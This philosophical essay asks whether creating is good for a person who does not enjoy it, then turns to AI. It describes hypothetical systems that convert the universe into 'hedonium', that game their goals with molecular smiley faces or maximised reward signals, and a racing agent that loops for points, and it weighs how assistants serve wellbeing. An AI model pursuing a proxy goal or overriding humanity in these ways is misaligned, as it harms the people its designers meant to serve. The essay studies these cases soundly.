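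A desire theorist might reply that Hannah should judge the operation by the desires she has now. But *The Desire Machine* points out that by this standard almost any change of desire looks bad, even when a child stops wanting to be an astronaut. If we judge instead by the desires people have afterwards, they should acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Wanting to take up woodworking would be better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting what one already has would be best of all.

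Another reply is that a change of desire is rational only if the new desires fit with the old ones, and Hannah's wish to leave the book unfinished doesn't come from anything she wanted before. Forrester objects that this would show only that she shouldn't have the operation, not that her life afterwards would be worse for her. Coherence is also a weak test, since Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia cohered with the rest of his desires.

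Forrester's own solution is that desires, like fears, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and desire is fitting when its object is desirable. The more fitting a desire is, the more satisfying it adds to wellbeing. Wanting to finish a good novel is presumably more fitting than wanting to leave it half done, so the operation would make Hannah worse off. Which desires are fitting can differ between individuals. Dog food is desirable for a dog but not for its owner, and writing could likewise be desirable for Hannah but not for her sister.

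Forrester accepts that this gives up pure subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes settle what is good for her. If finishing the novel does Hannah more good because it is more worth wanting, then her wanting it is only part of the explanation, and desire theory has become a hybrid theory.

### Two goods, or one good with two parts

Yudkowsky also held a hybrid view. He refused the discovery pill because he thought a discovery needs someone's joy to have its full value. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he doesn't say whether a joyless discovery has some of that value or none. To support his view, he says he wouldn't value a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody ever sees. But R, unlike the screensaver, is conscious and knows what she has written. Yudkowsky is also describing the future he would like to bring about, which may differ from what is good for the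 discoverer.

Philosophers have proposed several theories of this kind about wellbeing or a part of it. PhilPapers lists Susan Wolf's account, on which meaning, one aspect of a good life, consists in engaging in worthwhile projects. R's projects are worthwhile, but if engagement involves caring about them as P does, she isn't engaged in them. *Well-being as enjoying the good* (Kagan 2009) requires a person to take pleasure in objective goods she has. The connection between the pleasure and the goods has to be genuine, which includes her believing that they are good. A novelist who enjoys only her coffee breaks therefore doesn't benefit from her novel in this way. Neither does a woman who loves writing songs but thinks it a silly waste of time, though that verdict seems harsh.

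Such theories use G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, as Bradford does for achievement, so creating and enjoyment together can be worth more than the two would be separately. There are several ways to apply the principle to creating. Let *c* be how worthwhile a person's creating is and *e* how much she enjoys her life through it or in its place, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are artificial, but they make the differences easy to see:

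| How much each life is worth to the person | S: neither | Q: enjoyment only | R: creating only | P: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add the two:** *c* + *e* | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Require both:** *c* × *e* ÷ 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Count pleasure alone, but creating only if enjoyed:** *e* + (*c* × *e* ÷ 10) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| **Let each amplify the other:** *c* + *e* + (*c* × *e* ÷ 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

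P does better than Q in every row, so even if Rowland's 90% were right to prefer a real life to an equally pleasant one in a machine, that wouldn't tell us which row is correct. To find out, we have to ask how much creating adds to a joyless life. If the two goods add up, writing the novel is worth as much to R as it is to P, but if both are required, it is worth nothing to R. In *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, Woodard distinguishes theories that require both parts from those on which each part amplifies the value of the other. On an amplifying theory, R gains something from her novel, but P gains more from an equally good one.

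Multiplying the two scores works badly when someone suffers. If the stressed artist's enjoyment is −5 and her work scores 10, the product is −50. If her work scores only 2, the product is −10, so painting better would make her worse off. A theory that requires both enjoyment and good work needs a separate rule for suffering. It also has to say how much enjoyment is enough. If any amount will do, one pleasant afternoon in ten years could give Hannah the whole benefit of her novel.

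Requiring both also has the awkward implication that harmless pleasures, such as lying in a warm bath, do nobody any good unless their objects are worthwhile. The third formula in the table avoids this by letting pleasure count by itself. It fits both Crisp's verdict about R and the view that P is better off than Q.

A hedonist will ask how creating could add to the value of P's life if it adds nothing to R's. Crisp raises this question about appreciating Jane Austen. If appreciation can contribute to wellbeing alongside enjoyment, he asks, why can't it contribute on its own? One answer is Moore's principle that some things are valuable only in combination. Crisp can hardly reject this principle, because he cites Moore in the draft to defend his own claim that an experience and the person's desire for it are valuable only together.

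Simply adding the two goods can explain some of the appeal of hybrid theories. Compared with P, R has lost half of what made P's life good, and it is easy to conclude that she has nothing left. Comparing her with S corrects this mistake. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, makes a different criticism. He denies that the theories of Parfit, Wolf and Kagan really combine a subjective element with an objective one at the most fundamental level. If he is right, that is a problem for anyone who adopts a hybrid theory to get the attractions of both sides.

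Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, suggest that a single good can get part of its value from its objective features and part from someone's favouring it for no further reason. They discuss friendship and Rawls's grass-counter. Composing could work the same way. Suppose a young woman could do equally valuable work as a composer or a marine biologist. If she likes composing more, that could make it the better life for her, though her liking it isn't the only thing that makes composing good.

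### Rich experience without pleasure

R lacks enjoyment, but she still has the experience of thinking of ideas, weighing them and making choices. Some philosophers think experience of this kind can be good for people even when it isn't pleasant. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) repeats James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who was in great pain during his last illness but preferred to go without drugs that dulled his thinking. If Freud chose well for himself, pleasure isn't the only thing in the mind that matters.

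Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, defends experientialism, his theory that many things are good for people, that all of them are experiences, and that pleasure is only one element of a good experience. He imagines us looking forward to hearing an orchestra with a unique sound. If we were given the pleasure of the concert without the sound, we would be deeply disappointed. Kraut thinks it is open to question whether every good experience has to include some pleasure. Even if it did, it wouldn't follow that the pleasure is what makes the experience good, just as spices wouldn't be all that makes a good dinner taste good even if every good dinner contained them.

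This helps with the stressed artist. Kraut holds that frustration, anxiety and stress can deepen our experience when they form part of a larger whole, and that many of our best experiences involve challenges we fear we can't meet. So her years in the studio might be good for her partly because of the struggle. This wouldn't be true of stress unrelated to the painting, such as worry about the rent. If R's mind was as busy as P's, Kraut can say that R gained something from writing. But he also thinks fascination, wonder and excitement help make experience rich, and it is hard to know how much of these R could have left once Crisp has removed all enjoyment and suffering.

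Kraut holds that an experience is equally good for the person having it whether or not it is illusory. He imagines a three-year-old who chooses an endless experience of eating chocolate cake. He thinks she chooses badly because the experience is so narrow, and that her choice would be just as poor if the cake were real. *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being* (Theunissen, 2023) explains how Kraut extends this view to creative work in a later book. He argues that no machine could give someone the experience of thinking a thought without her thinking it. A novelist in a suitable machine would therefore work out a real plot and find real sentences. If the text in her head matched one that another novelist had written on paper, Kraut would say the two women's lives were equally good for them.

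The first of Theunissen's two objections is that success often depends on more than how things seem to the person. A mathematician may believe she has found a proof when her reasoning contains a mistake. Kraut holds that the mistake makes no difference to her experience, and so none to how well her life goes. Theunissen finds this implausible, because the mathematician tried to do something and failed. Similarly, if novels exist to give readers a certain kind of experience, a novel that exists only in a machine can't do that, while an unread manuscript at least could. If people do read the manuscript and it moves them, Theunissen thinks the novelist's life goes better even if the novelist never finds out, so the benefit isn't just pleasure in a job well done.

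The mathematician is the stronger example, because getting the reasoning right is part of doing mathematics. Whether a novelist needs readers depends on what she set out to do. Ruth didn't intend to share her songs, so she could succeed without an audience, and she could have succeeded in a simulation too.

Theunissen's second objection concerns a case that Kraut adapts from Aristotle. A mathematician solves a hard problem in her sleep but remembers nothing when she wakes. Kraut says this does her no good, and concludes that the value of solving problems lies in the conscious experience of exploring them. Theunissen replies that even if only conscious activities are good for us, we needn't do them for the sake of being conscious. The mathematician has also lost the chance to write up her proof and discuss it with colleagues. The reply works equally well against a hedonist who appeals to R.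 Even if creating is good for people only when they enjoy it, the enjoyment could be a condition of the benefit without being the whole benefit.

It is less clear that Theunissen can say R benefited. Theunissen's theory is that people live well by successfully pursuing worthwhile ends that suit them and that they value. Valuing an end means believing in it, being steadily motivated by it, planning around it, and being prone to feel something when it goes well or badly. R meets the first three conditions but isn't prone to those feelings. The stressed artist may fit the theory better, if part of her stress is the fear of painting badly.

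### What a joyless creator could gain

One reason for denying that R gained anything is the idea that nothing can improve a person's life without affecting her experience. But Hawkins shows that this "experience requirement" can mean two things. It can mean that a good life must include certain good experiences. L. W. Sumner's view includes a requirement of this sort. He holds that wellbeing is authentic happiness, so R, who isn't happy, has none. The requirement can also mean only that whatever affects a person's wellbeing must enter her experience. Hawkins describes, but doesn't defend, a view on which facts about the world can be good for people, but only if they know about them. R knows she wrote a great novel, so on that view having written it could have been good for her.

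A more serious worry is that the novel did not interest or move her. Heathwood quotes Peter Railton, who thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if what was good for her failed to engage her at all. Anyone who says that R benefited has to accept some of this alienation. If the values of creating and enjoyment simply add up, they must accept more, since a good enough body of work could then make up for any amount of misery. A composer's wretched life, for example, could be excellent for him because his quartets were so good.

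Requiring enjoyment avoids this but has a strange implication for people who stop enjoying their work. Imagine a composer who has loved her work for twenty years and then falls into a depression from which she never recovers. She finishes her last symphony feeling nothing. If creating is good only when the creator enjoys it, then finishing the symphony did her no more good than staying in bed would have. I find that hard to accept, although I think finishing it did her much less good than writing the symphonies she loved working on.

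An amplifying theory gives both results if creating has fairly little value on its own and severe suffering counts heavily against it. Its defenders still have to say how little, and nobody has a good way to measure that. On this theory, the stressed artist has a strong reason to look for a way of working that she likes, and to stop if the stress gets bad enough. But she can still think that she gained something from the paintings she hated making.

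## What would an AI system told to maximise pleasure do with creative work?

If an artificial intelligence (AI) system powerful enough to reshape everyone's lives had pleasure as its only goal, it would keep composers at work only if nothing else produced more pleasure from the same resources. Several writers on AI expect that something else would. Knowing which theory of wellbeing is true would therefore matter much more to the system's designers than to a composer who loves composing, who seldom needs to know because she does well on nearly every theory.

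### From songs to bliss

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, without the activity that normally brings it. The name comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI system to promote one human value and picks happiness. He thinks choosing freedom, justice or self-development instead would raise similar problems.

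In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie will return in fifty years, ask for a set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that we should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. If we give the genie this principle, Muehlhauser and Helm expect it to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience there is.

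Matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible is called "hedonium". Bostrom describes how a system might make it efficiently. It could leave out memory, perception, language and planning if pleasure doesn't need them, and it could make many minds share the same machinery. A mind without memory or language couldn't write a novel, so the system would remove the ability to create as well as the novels.

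The argument has five steps:

1. The system's only goal is to produce as much pleasure as it can.
2. Some ways of using its resources produce more pleasure than others.
3. A composer's life uses a lot of resources on things other than pleasure, such as remembering drafts, planning and being stuck.
4. An advanced enough system could produce pleasure without these things.
5. So it would stop spending resources on composing and spend them on pleasure alone.

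The fourth step is a prediction and could be wrong. But even if only composing could give the pleasure of composing, the system would have no reason to preserve that particular pleasure. It would keep composers only if composing produced the most pleasure for the resources used. The system could also change people's brains and tastes, which hedonists often take as given when they say that creating is hard to replace.

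Desire theory does not protect creative work any better. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that it might be easier for a system told to satisfy human desires to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Everyone could satisfy that desire at once, whereas people's present desires conflict with one another.

### Counting smiles

Some well-known stories about such systems are really about measuring pleasure badly. In Bostrom's examples, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies has summarised, a system told to make us smile might paralyse our faces. If its programmers forbade it to touch our facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A system told to make us happy might put electrodes in our pleasure centres.

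The problem remains if the system learns its goal from examples. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), trainers show a system pictures of happy, smiling people and label them as good. While the system is weak, it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything within reach with molecule-sized smiley faces.

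A hedonist should be as horrified as anyone by a system that makes molecular smiley faces, because the faces feel nothing. In a similar example from Muehlhauser and Helm, a system that counts any reward signal as pleasure might build trillions of tiny minds, each raising its own signal to the highest possible number. It isn't clear that this would feel like anything. Brain science may not settle what to measure either. If wanting and liking are as separate as the rat experiments suggest, a system that maximised dopamine could fill the world with craving rather than pleasure.

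To test hedonism, we have to suppose that the system measures pleasure correctly and that the tiny minds really are in bliss.

### Many things worth having

Critics of such goals often say that human values are too complex to reduce to one thing. According to *Complexity of Value*, a short guide to essays on this idea, if nobody can compress what humans want into a simple function, it is hard to build a powerful AI system that does what they want. The guide recommends the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of essays on the kinds of happiness people would most like to have, given that many would refuse pleasure from an electrode. It also recommends *Thou Art Godshatter*, which uses evolutionary psychology to explain why people value so many different things.

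In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky counts art, science, love, freedom and friendship among the things he values for their own sake. He grants that what people do tends to make them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason for doing it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he will be in less pain, but that may not be his main reason for taking it. To show that people value only happiness, one would have to show that nothing else matters to them except as a means to it. It would not be enough to show that happiness figures in all their decisions, or even that it always matters most.

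Yudkowsky also cares whether people reach a happy state through their own efforts. He would think worse of a happy life that a powerful agent had secretly arranged, even if the person never noticed. Hannah might therefore lose something if an AI system quietly steered her towards each good idea for her novel, though she would still write every word and enjoy it just as much.

The complexity of value is a good reason not to give an AI system pleasure as its only goal if we want a world with novels in it. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside whether morality has an objective basis and ask only which instructions would produce a universe we want. They conclude from our dislike of the blissful universe that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. A hedonist can agree and still deny that the other things we value are good for us in themselves. The evolutionary explanation doesn't refute hedonism either,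 since Crisp used a similar one to defend it.

### If hedonism is true

A hedonist can answer that the universe of tiny blissful minds is the best possible outcome and that we are wrong to recoil from it. These minds would not be bored, lonely or disappointed, and they would not miss music. We imagine that living through one experience for ever would become tedious, but tedium is unpleasant, so the system would have left it out.

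The hedonist can explain why we recoil by borrowing Silverstein's point that we formed our desires in a world without such machines. If only experience matters, the world full of artists should shock us instead. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that if hedonism is true, a future rich in achievement, understanding and friendship might waste an enormous quantity of resources that could have supported "happiness machines".

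Some defenders of engineered bliss don't want to replace people. *Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay from the blog Qualia Computing, explores how people could be happy all the time without regretting it, but acknowledges that current methods work badly. Stimulants and opioids lose their effect and leave people anxious or low, and people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. Electrodes seem to keep working, but mice that can stimulate themselves neglect food and sleep.

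However, the essay imagines a sustainable high that makes people about ten times more motivated to explore the world and work on projects. If that were possible, a composer could be in bliss and write more than ever. But a system whose only goal was pleasure would have no reason to choose this kind of bliss over one that took fewer resources to produce and in which nobody wrote anything.

Not every hedonist would choose an endless loop of the same pleasure. Bramble holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to a life, so on his view each mind would get all the benefit the first time. A system that followed Bramble might give its minds a constant supply of new pleasures, or make a vast number of minds that each lived only briefly, and neither option would require anyone to compose anything.

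Hedonism about wellbeing implies that an AI system should replace us only if we add at least three assumptions. The value of an outcome must depend only on the total wellbeing in it, the pleasure of minds that don't yet exist must count as much as ours, and it must be right to bring about the best outcome even by killing people. Someone could believe that only pleasure is good for Hannah and reject all three. But if the system offered her a life of greater pleasure without writing, this hedonist would have to say that she would be better off accepting.

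Much of our horror at the replacement of humanity is horror at the deaths, so it is poor evidence about the value of creative work. A fairer comparison is between two universes that nobody has yet lived in. One will contain only tiny blissful minds, and the other will contain people who write, build and discover things but are somewhat less happy. Many of us would still choose the second, but a hedonist will say that we are again going by what we happen to like.

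Another reply is that a goal can be a personal choice rather than an objective truth. If there are no objective facts about value, neither someone who wants a universe of bliss nor someone who wants one with novels in it is mistaken. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, suspects that there is no objective morality. He suggests that if we instruct a system to follow objective morality, we could also tell it to shut down or do something harmless should it find that there isn't any.

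If this reply is right, neither we nor the hedonist can claim that the other is in error. We would then have to decide whose goals the system should serve. Even agreeing to maximise pleasure might not settle the matter. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that without objective facts about value, two people with that goal could still disagree about which experiences are best. Each might think that the other's universe lacked most of the value it could have had.

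### A hundred units of resources

Adding creative work to the system's list of goods may not be enough to protect it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the system has 100 units of resources. Each unit spent on bliss produces 10 units of pleasure and no creation, while each unit spent on creative lives produces 1 unit of pleasure and 4 of creation. Let *p* be the total pleasure and *c* the total creation. The table compares adding these totals with taking the square root of their product, which requires some of both.

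| Units spent on bliss | Pleasure (*p*) | Creation (*c*) | Add the two: *p* + *c* | Require both: √(*p* × *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 400 | 500 | 200 |
| **44** | 496 | 224 | 720 | 333 |
| **99** | 991 | 4 | 995 | 63 |
| **100** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

If the system adds pleasure and creation together, it will put everything into bliss, because each unit it moves there from creative lives gains 9 units of pleasure and loses only 4 of creation. If it requires both goods, it scores highest by putting about 44 units into bliss, and it scores zero if it puts everything there.

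We could still add the two goods together but give creation more weight. If each unit of creation counted for more than 2¼ units of pleasure, the system would spend all its resources on creative lives. But if bliss later took only a hundredth of the resources to produce, the weight would have to be about 250 to have the same effect. Under the rule that requires both goods, the system would never spend more than half its resources on bliss, however few were needed to produce it.

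An amplifying theory gives a result in between. If we add the last two columns together, the best division puts about 80 units into bliss and 20 into creative lives.

It also matters whether the two goods must occur in the same life. If the system spends 44 units on bliss, it makes some minds that enjoy everything but create nothing, and others that create a lot but enjoy it only a little. Most hybrid theories would not count this as a success, because they require both goods in the same person. If the square-root rule applies to each unit separately, a unit of bliss is worth nothing and a creative unit is worth 2. The system should then spend all 100 units on creative lives, for a total value of 200.

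Forethought suggests more generally that the value of the future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If five independent factors are each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, each averages one half, but their product averages about 0.03. On this model, a future that did well in most respects could still lose nearly all its value because it contained no creative activity. But multiplying also implies that harmless bliss is worthless if nobody creates anything, which is hard to accept.

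### One galaxy for everyone else

In a passage that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom writes that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, an AI system that did what was morally right might turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium. We would probably all die, because simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the system turn the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium. He thinks this choice is consistent with giving morality great weight.

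Haggstrom disagrees, because the choice affects only the Milky Way and so the amount of bliss elsewhere is irrelevant. Keeping our galaxy might mean having 10²⁴ thriving beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be far worse than any wrong humans have ever done. Haggstrom admits to sharing Bostrom's preference anyway, but doesn't see how to reconcile it with taking morality seriously.

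Haggstrom is right about someone who is certain that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. In the example, setting aside one unit for creative lives reduces pleasure by 9 units, and that loss is just as bad whether there are 991 units of pleasure elsewhere or none. But for someone who is unsure, the preserve could be worth this small loss in case the theory is false. It reduces pleasure by less than 1% and raises the combined score from 0 to 63, nearly a fifth of the best possible. The preserve helps much less if pleasure and creation have to occur in the same life, because the score then rises only to 2 out of a possible 200.

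### Choosing under uncertainty

Suppose the designers think it equally likely that only pleasure matters and that the rule requiring both totals is correct. They could score the best outcome on each view as 1 and an empty universe as 0, then choose the division with the highest average score. That would put about 69 units into bliss and achieve 72% of the best possible score on the first view and 89% on the second. If they used the raw numbers from the table instead, about 91 units would go into bliss, because the best score is 1,000 on the pleasure-only view and 333 on the other. Neither theory determines which scale the designers should use.

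Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought find the same difficulty when they compare two plans for the future. The safer plan has a 90% chance of a "common-sense utopia", in which people are free, happy and well off. The more ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a nearly ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They consider three utilitarian views that disagree about whether there is a limit to how good or bad a future can be. The ambitious plan is far worse than extinction on one way of putting these views on a common scale, and much better than the safer plan on another.

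At present, hedonists and their opponents can agree on a great deal, because people need health, money and education whichever theory is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down as technology improves, because people will be able to pursue pleasure or other goods much more precisely. They measure the value of a future by asking what gamble we would trade it for. If we would trade it for an even chance of a nearly ideal future or extinction, it is worth less than half as much as the nearly ideal one. On this measure, acting on the wrong theory of wellbeing could lose almost all the value the future might have had.

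In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one would be barren. Even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth only that much. If hedonism is true, a galaxy of novelists who all had wonderful lives could still fall enormously short of what was possible.

People who disagree might also bargain. *Convergence and Compromise* describes one group that wants a common-sense utopia and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. The deal works because the first group is satisfied with one galaxy. It wouldn't satisfy people who think twice as many creative lives would be twice as good.

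Bargaining also requires that both groups still exist. The Golem Genie never reconsiders its instructions, and a universe of minds without language would contain nobody who could notice that hedonism was false. People who continue to write and argue could still choose bliss later, so designers who are unsure have a reason to wait. But if hedonism is true, every year of delay loses a vast amount of pleasure, and a designer who was nearly certain of it might think the risk of being wrong was worth taking.

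## Can a fuller account of wellbeing be built into an AI system's values?

Even developers of ordinary AI assistants have to decide what counts as helping someone. Suppose the nurse, instead of spending a year of evenings on her song, asks an assistant, "Write me a song to play to my friends." The assistant can produce a decent one in seconds, which is ideal if she needs something to sing on Saturday. But she may have wanted for years to write a song herself, and asked for a finished one only because she didn't know how to begin.

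If so, the assistant can't give her what she wants by doing what she asked. It can help someone get to Rome by booking the flight, but it can't run ten miles for someone who wants to have run them herself. A finished song may even make things harder for her, since she would compare any line she thinks of afterwards with one that already works.

To treat these cases differently, an assistant needs some account of what is good for her. Developers could have it follow her preferences, promote a list of goods, or draw on several theories of wellbeing at once.

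### Following her preferences

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished several goals that researchers had tended to treat as one. An AI system could follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, or the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. It could also aim at her wellbeing, or at moral values more broadly.

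Following instructions literally is risky, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel's modern example is an AI system trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An assistant that understood the nurse's intentions would avoid such mistakes, and might choose chords she can play. But the intention she expressed was still for the assistant to write the song.

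An assistant that relied on revealed preferences would supply more songs if she kept the first and came back for another. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. She might have asked because she wanted a song for Saturday, or because she wanted to write one but felt stuck. Her requests don't show the evenings she might have spent writing. Gabriel also warns that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so those who have had few opportunities may want less. A woman whose teachers told her she wasn't musical may never have thought she could write a song.

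Informed preferences come closer. We can ask what the nurse would choose if she knew how both versions of her year would turn out. But the assistant would then have to act on a guess about her choice instead of on what she says she wants. She might also still prefer the ready-made song, just as the fully informed grass-counter still prefers counting grass, and then this approach would give the assistant no reason to think she had missed anything.

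### Giving the assistant a list

A list of goods that included achievement or self-expression would give the assistant a reason to leave some of the work to her even if she hadn't asked it to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter on wellbeing and mentions research linking wellbeing to creative and artistic work. It also discusses self-determination theory, which holds that people tend to do badly without autonomy, competence or close relationships.

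These goods conflict in the nurse's case. Writing the whole song for her doesn't build her competence, but refusing overrides her choice and may disappoint her friends if she has nothing to sing on Saturday. A list of goods gives no way to weigh them. Ranking creative work first wouldn't help either, because a system that maximised it might behave as badly as one that maximised pleasure, for example by hiding good songs from the nurse so that she had to write her own.

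Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant could offer several plans that balance a person's goals differently, and let her choose. It might offer her a choice of a finished song, a first verse to continue, or some questions to get her started. The assistant would use its account of wellbeing to decide which options to show her, and she would pick the one she prefers.

### Drawing on several theories

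In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, has concentrated on preventing harm. They call for systems that also support human flourishing. The group includes researchers at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe four theories of wellbeing (hedonism, desire theory, objective list theory and perfectionism) and recommend that developers combine them instead of choosing one. They say that developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, and that achieving those goals brings satisfaction and happiness.

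When things go well, exercising one's capacities also brings happiness. But an artist who finds painting acutely stressful exercises her capacities without the happiness. If she asks an AI assistant to finish a canvas, hedonism may favour doing it, while perfectionism favours leaving it to her. A system that draws on both theories still has to do one or the other.

Laukkonen and colleagues would leave the decision to the artist. They distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals someone else imposes on her. The nurse could tell her assistant to discuss her drafts but never supply a line, and the assistant could later hold her to that.

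A critic could fairly say that this approach is close to following the nurse's long-term preferences, but the two differ when she hasn't thought about writing the song herself. Writing it might still be good for her, which gives an assistant that draws on several theories a reason to suggest it that an assistant following only her preferences would lack.

| What guides the assistant | What it does when the nurse asks for a song | How it could fail her |
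|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Writes the song | She wanted to have written it |
| **Revealed preferences** | Writes the song, and more if she keeps asking | She gives up the idea of writing, and her behaviour looks like contentment |
| **Informed preferences** | Estimates what she would choose if she knew how things would turn out | It guesses wrongly about someone it hardly knows |
| **A list of goods** | Leaves the main decisions to her and helps with chords and rhymes | She needed a song by Saturday |
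| **Several theories** | Asks what the song is for, then writes it or helps her write it | The theories disagree and so, on different days, does she |

Asking the user seems the best policy. Answering takes her a few seconds, and she can change her mind tomorrow, whereas people could not undo the conversion of their galaxy into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Even a convinced hedonist should accept the question, since the user might enjoy writing more than she expects. But an assistant that asked about the deeper purpose of every email would soon be unbearable, so developers still have to decide when it should ask.

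### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidelines for their models. One aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI makes as many of its instructions as it can into defaults that users can override. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI said that models should try to understand a user's goals and clarify uncertain details, but should avoid "steering users with an agenda". So an assistant may ask the nurse what the song is for, but it shouldn't push her to write it.

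When two instructions from the same person conflict, OpenAI also gives priority to the later one. Suppose the nurse has told the assistant never to supply a line, but later in the same conversation, on a bad evening, she types, "Just give me the line." On a plain reading of the rule, the assistant should give it to her. Laukkonen and colleagues want models that can, when necessary, resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. An assistant could partly satisfy both the rule and this aim by reminding her of what she said and supplying the line if she asked again.

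*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, is closer to a theory of wellbeing. Askell and colleagues deny that helpfulness means "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", and want it to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". They also want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These aims could conflict on the nurse's bad evening, when it may be in her deep interest to find the line herself but she decides to ask for it.

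OpenAI's October 2025 guidelines warn against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, but that has little to do with whether people write their own songs. Anthropic's test is more useful here, because it is based on whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. Someone who asks for code may or may not want to learn programming. The same is true of someone who asks for a song, and the assistant often can't tell whether the person wants to learn.

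### Who writes the list?

Philosophers still dispute whether creating is good for people, so anyone who builds that view into a system used by millions is taking a side. An article in Lawfare describes the values in Anthropic's constitution as "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) because they centre on the autonomous individual. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration recognises a right to take part in cultural life, but the nurse does that when she sings somebody else's song, so an assistant couldn't use this right to work out whether she would be better off writing one.

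Gabriel answers the general worry by arguing that developers needn't identify the true moral theory, only principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. Some developers have consulted the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about a thousand Americans draft principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some of the guidelines that respondents disagreed with. Such procedures make the choice of values more legitimate, but they don't make it correct. A fair vote could leave creative activity off the list if most people are happy to have songs written for them.

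Cultures may also disagree about what is worth making. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast the existentialist emphasis on being the author of one's own life with Confucian ideals of harmony and Buddhist ideals of freedom from craving. In a culture where a singer's task is to pass on old songs exactly as she learned them, an assistant that kept encouraging her to write original ones would be mistaken about what is good for her. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that communities adapt models to their own values, perhaps by buying add-ons from competing suppliers. This would help the singer, but people would choose add-ons according to their preferences, and the ones that flattered them might sell best.

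Laukkonen and colleagues also consider the charge of paternalism. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients benefit from superior knowledge but make the final decision. This somewhat overstates what assistants know. A doctor knows more about medicine than her patients do, but nobody has shown that an AI developer knows better than the nurse whether she should spend her evenings writing. So the assistant should be free to tell her what she might miss, but not to withhold the song, which she could get from another assistant anyway.

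### Counting songs

Developers who wanted an assistant to support creative activity would also need to measure whether it did. Even to measure pleasure, researchers have to rely on proxies such as people's own reports, and Gabriel and colleagues warn that plausible proxies can be poor ones. In one study, illness explained only 20% of the variation in how well people near the end of life said they were doing, though one might expect it to explain most of it.

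Developers can ask the nurse whether she is satisfied, and she can answer by pressing a button. It is less clear how they should measure creative activity. If they counted finished songs, the assistant would do best by writing them for her, and if they counted hours of work, it would do best by being slow and unhelpful. Counting the words she wrote herself seems better, but it would miss much of her judgement if she read ten suggested lines, saw what was wrong with nine, and changed the tenth.

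Laukkonen and colleagues favour measuring whether an assistant helps people finish a task while building the skills to do it alone later. They also want long-term studies of people's autonomy and mastery. These measures would distinguish a good teacher from a ghostwriter, but they track learning rather than creating. An old composer is still creating when he writes a quartet, even if his skills have stopped improving.

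Gabriel and colleagues also raise the problem that people adapt to the systems they use. If the nurse got used to ready-made songs and stopped wanting to write, her satisfaction scores might well rise. This would resemble Forrester's desire machine, except that the change would be gradual and require no operation. If creating has final value, she would still have lost something, and an assistant that learned only from her ratings would have learned to make that loss more likely.

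### Making things with AI help

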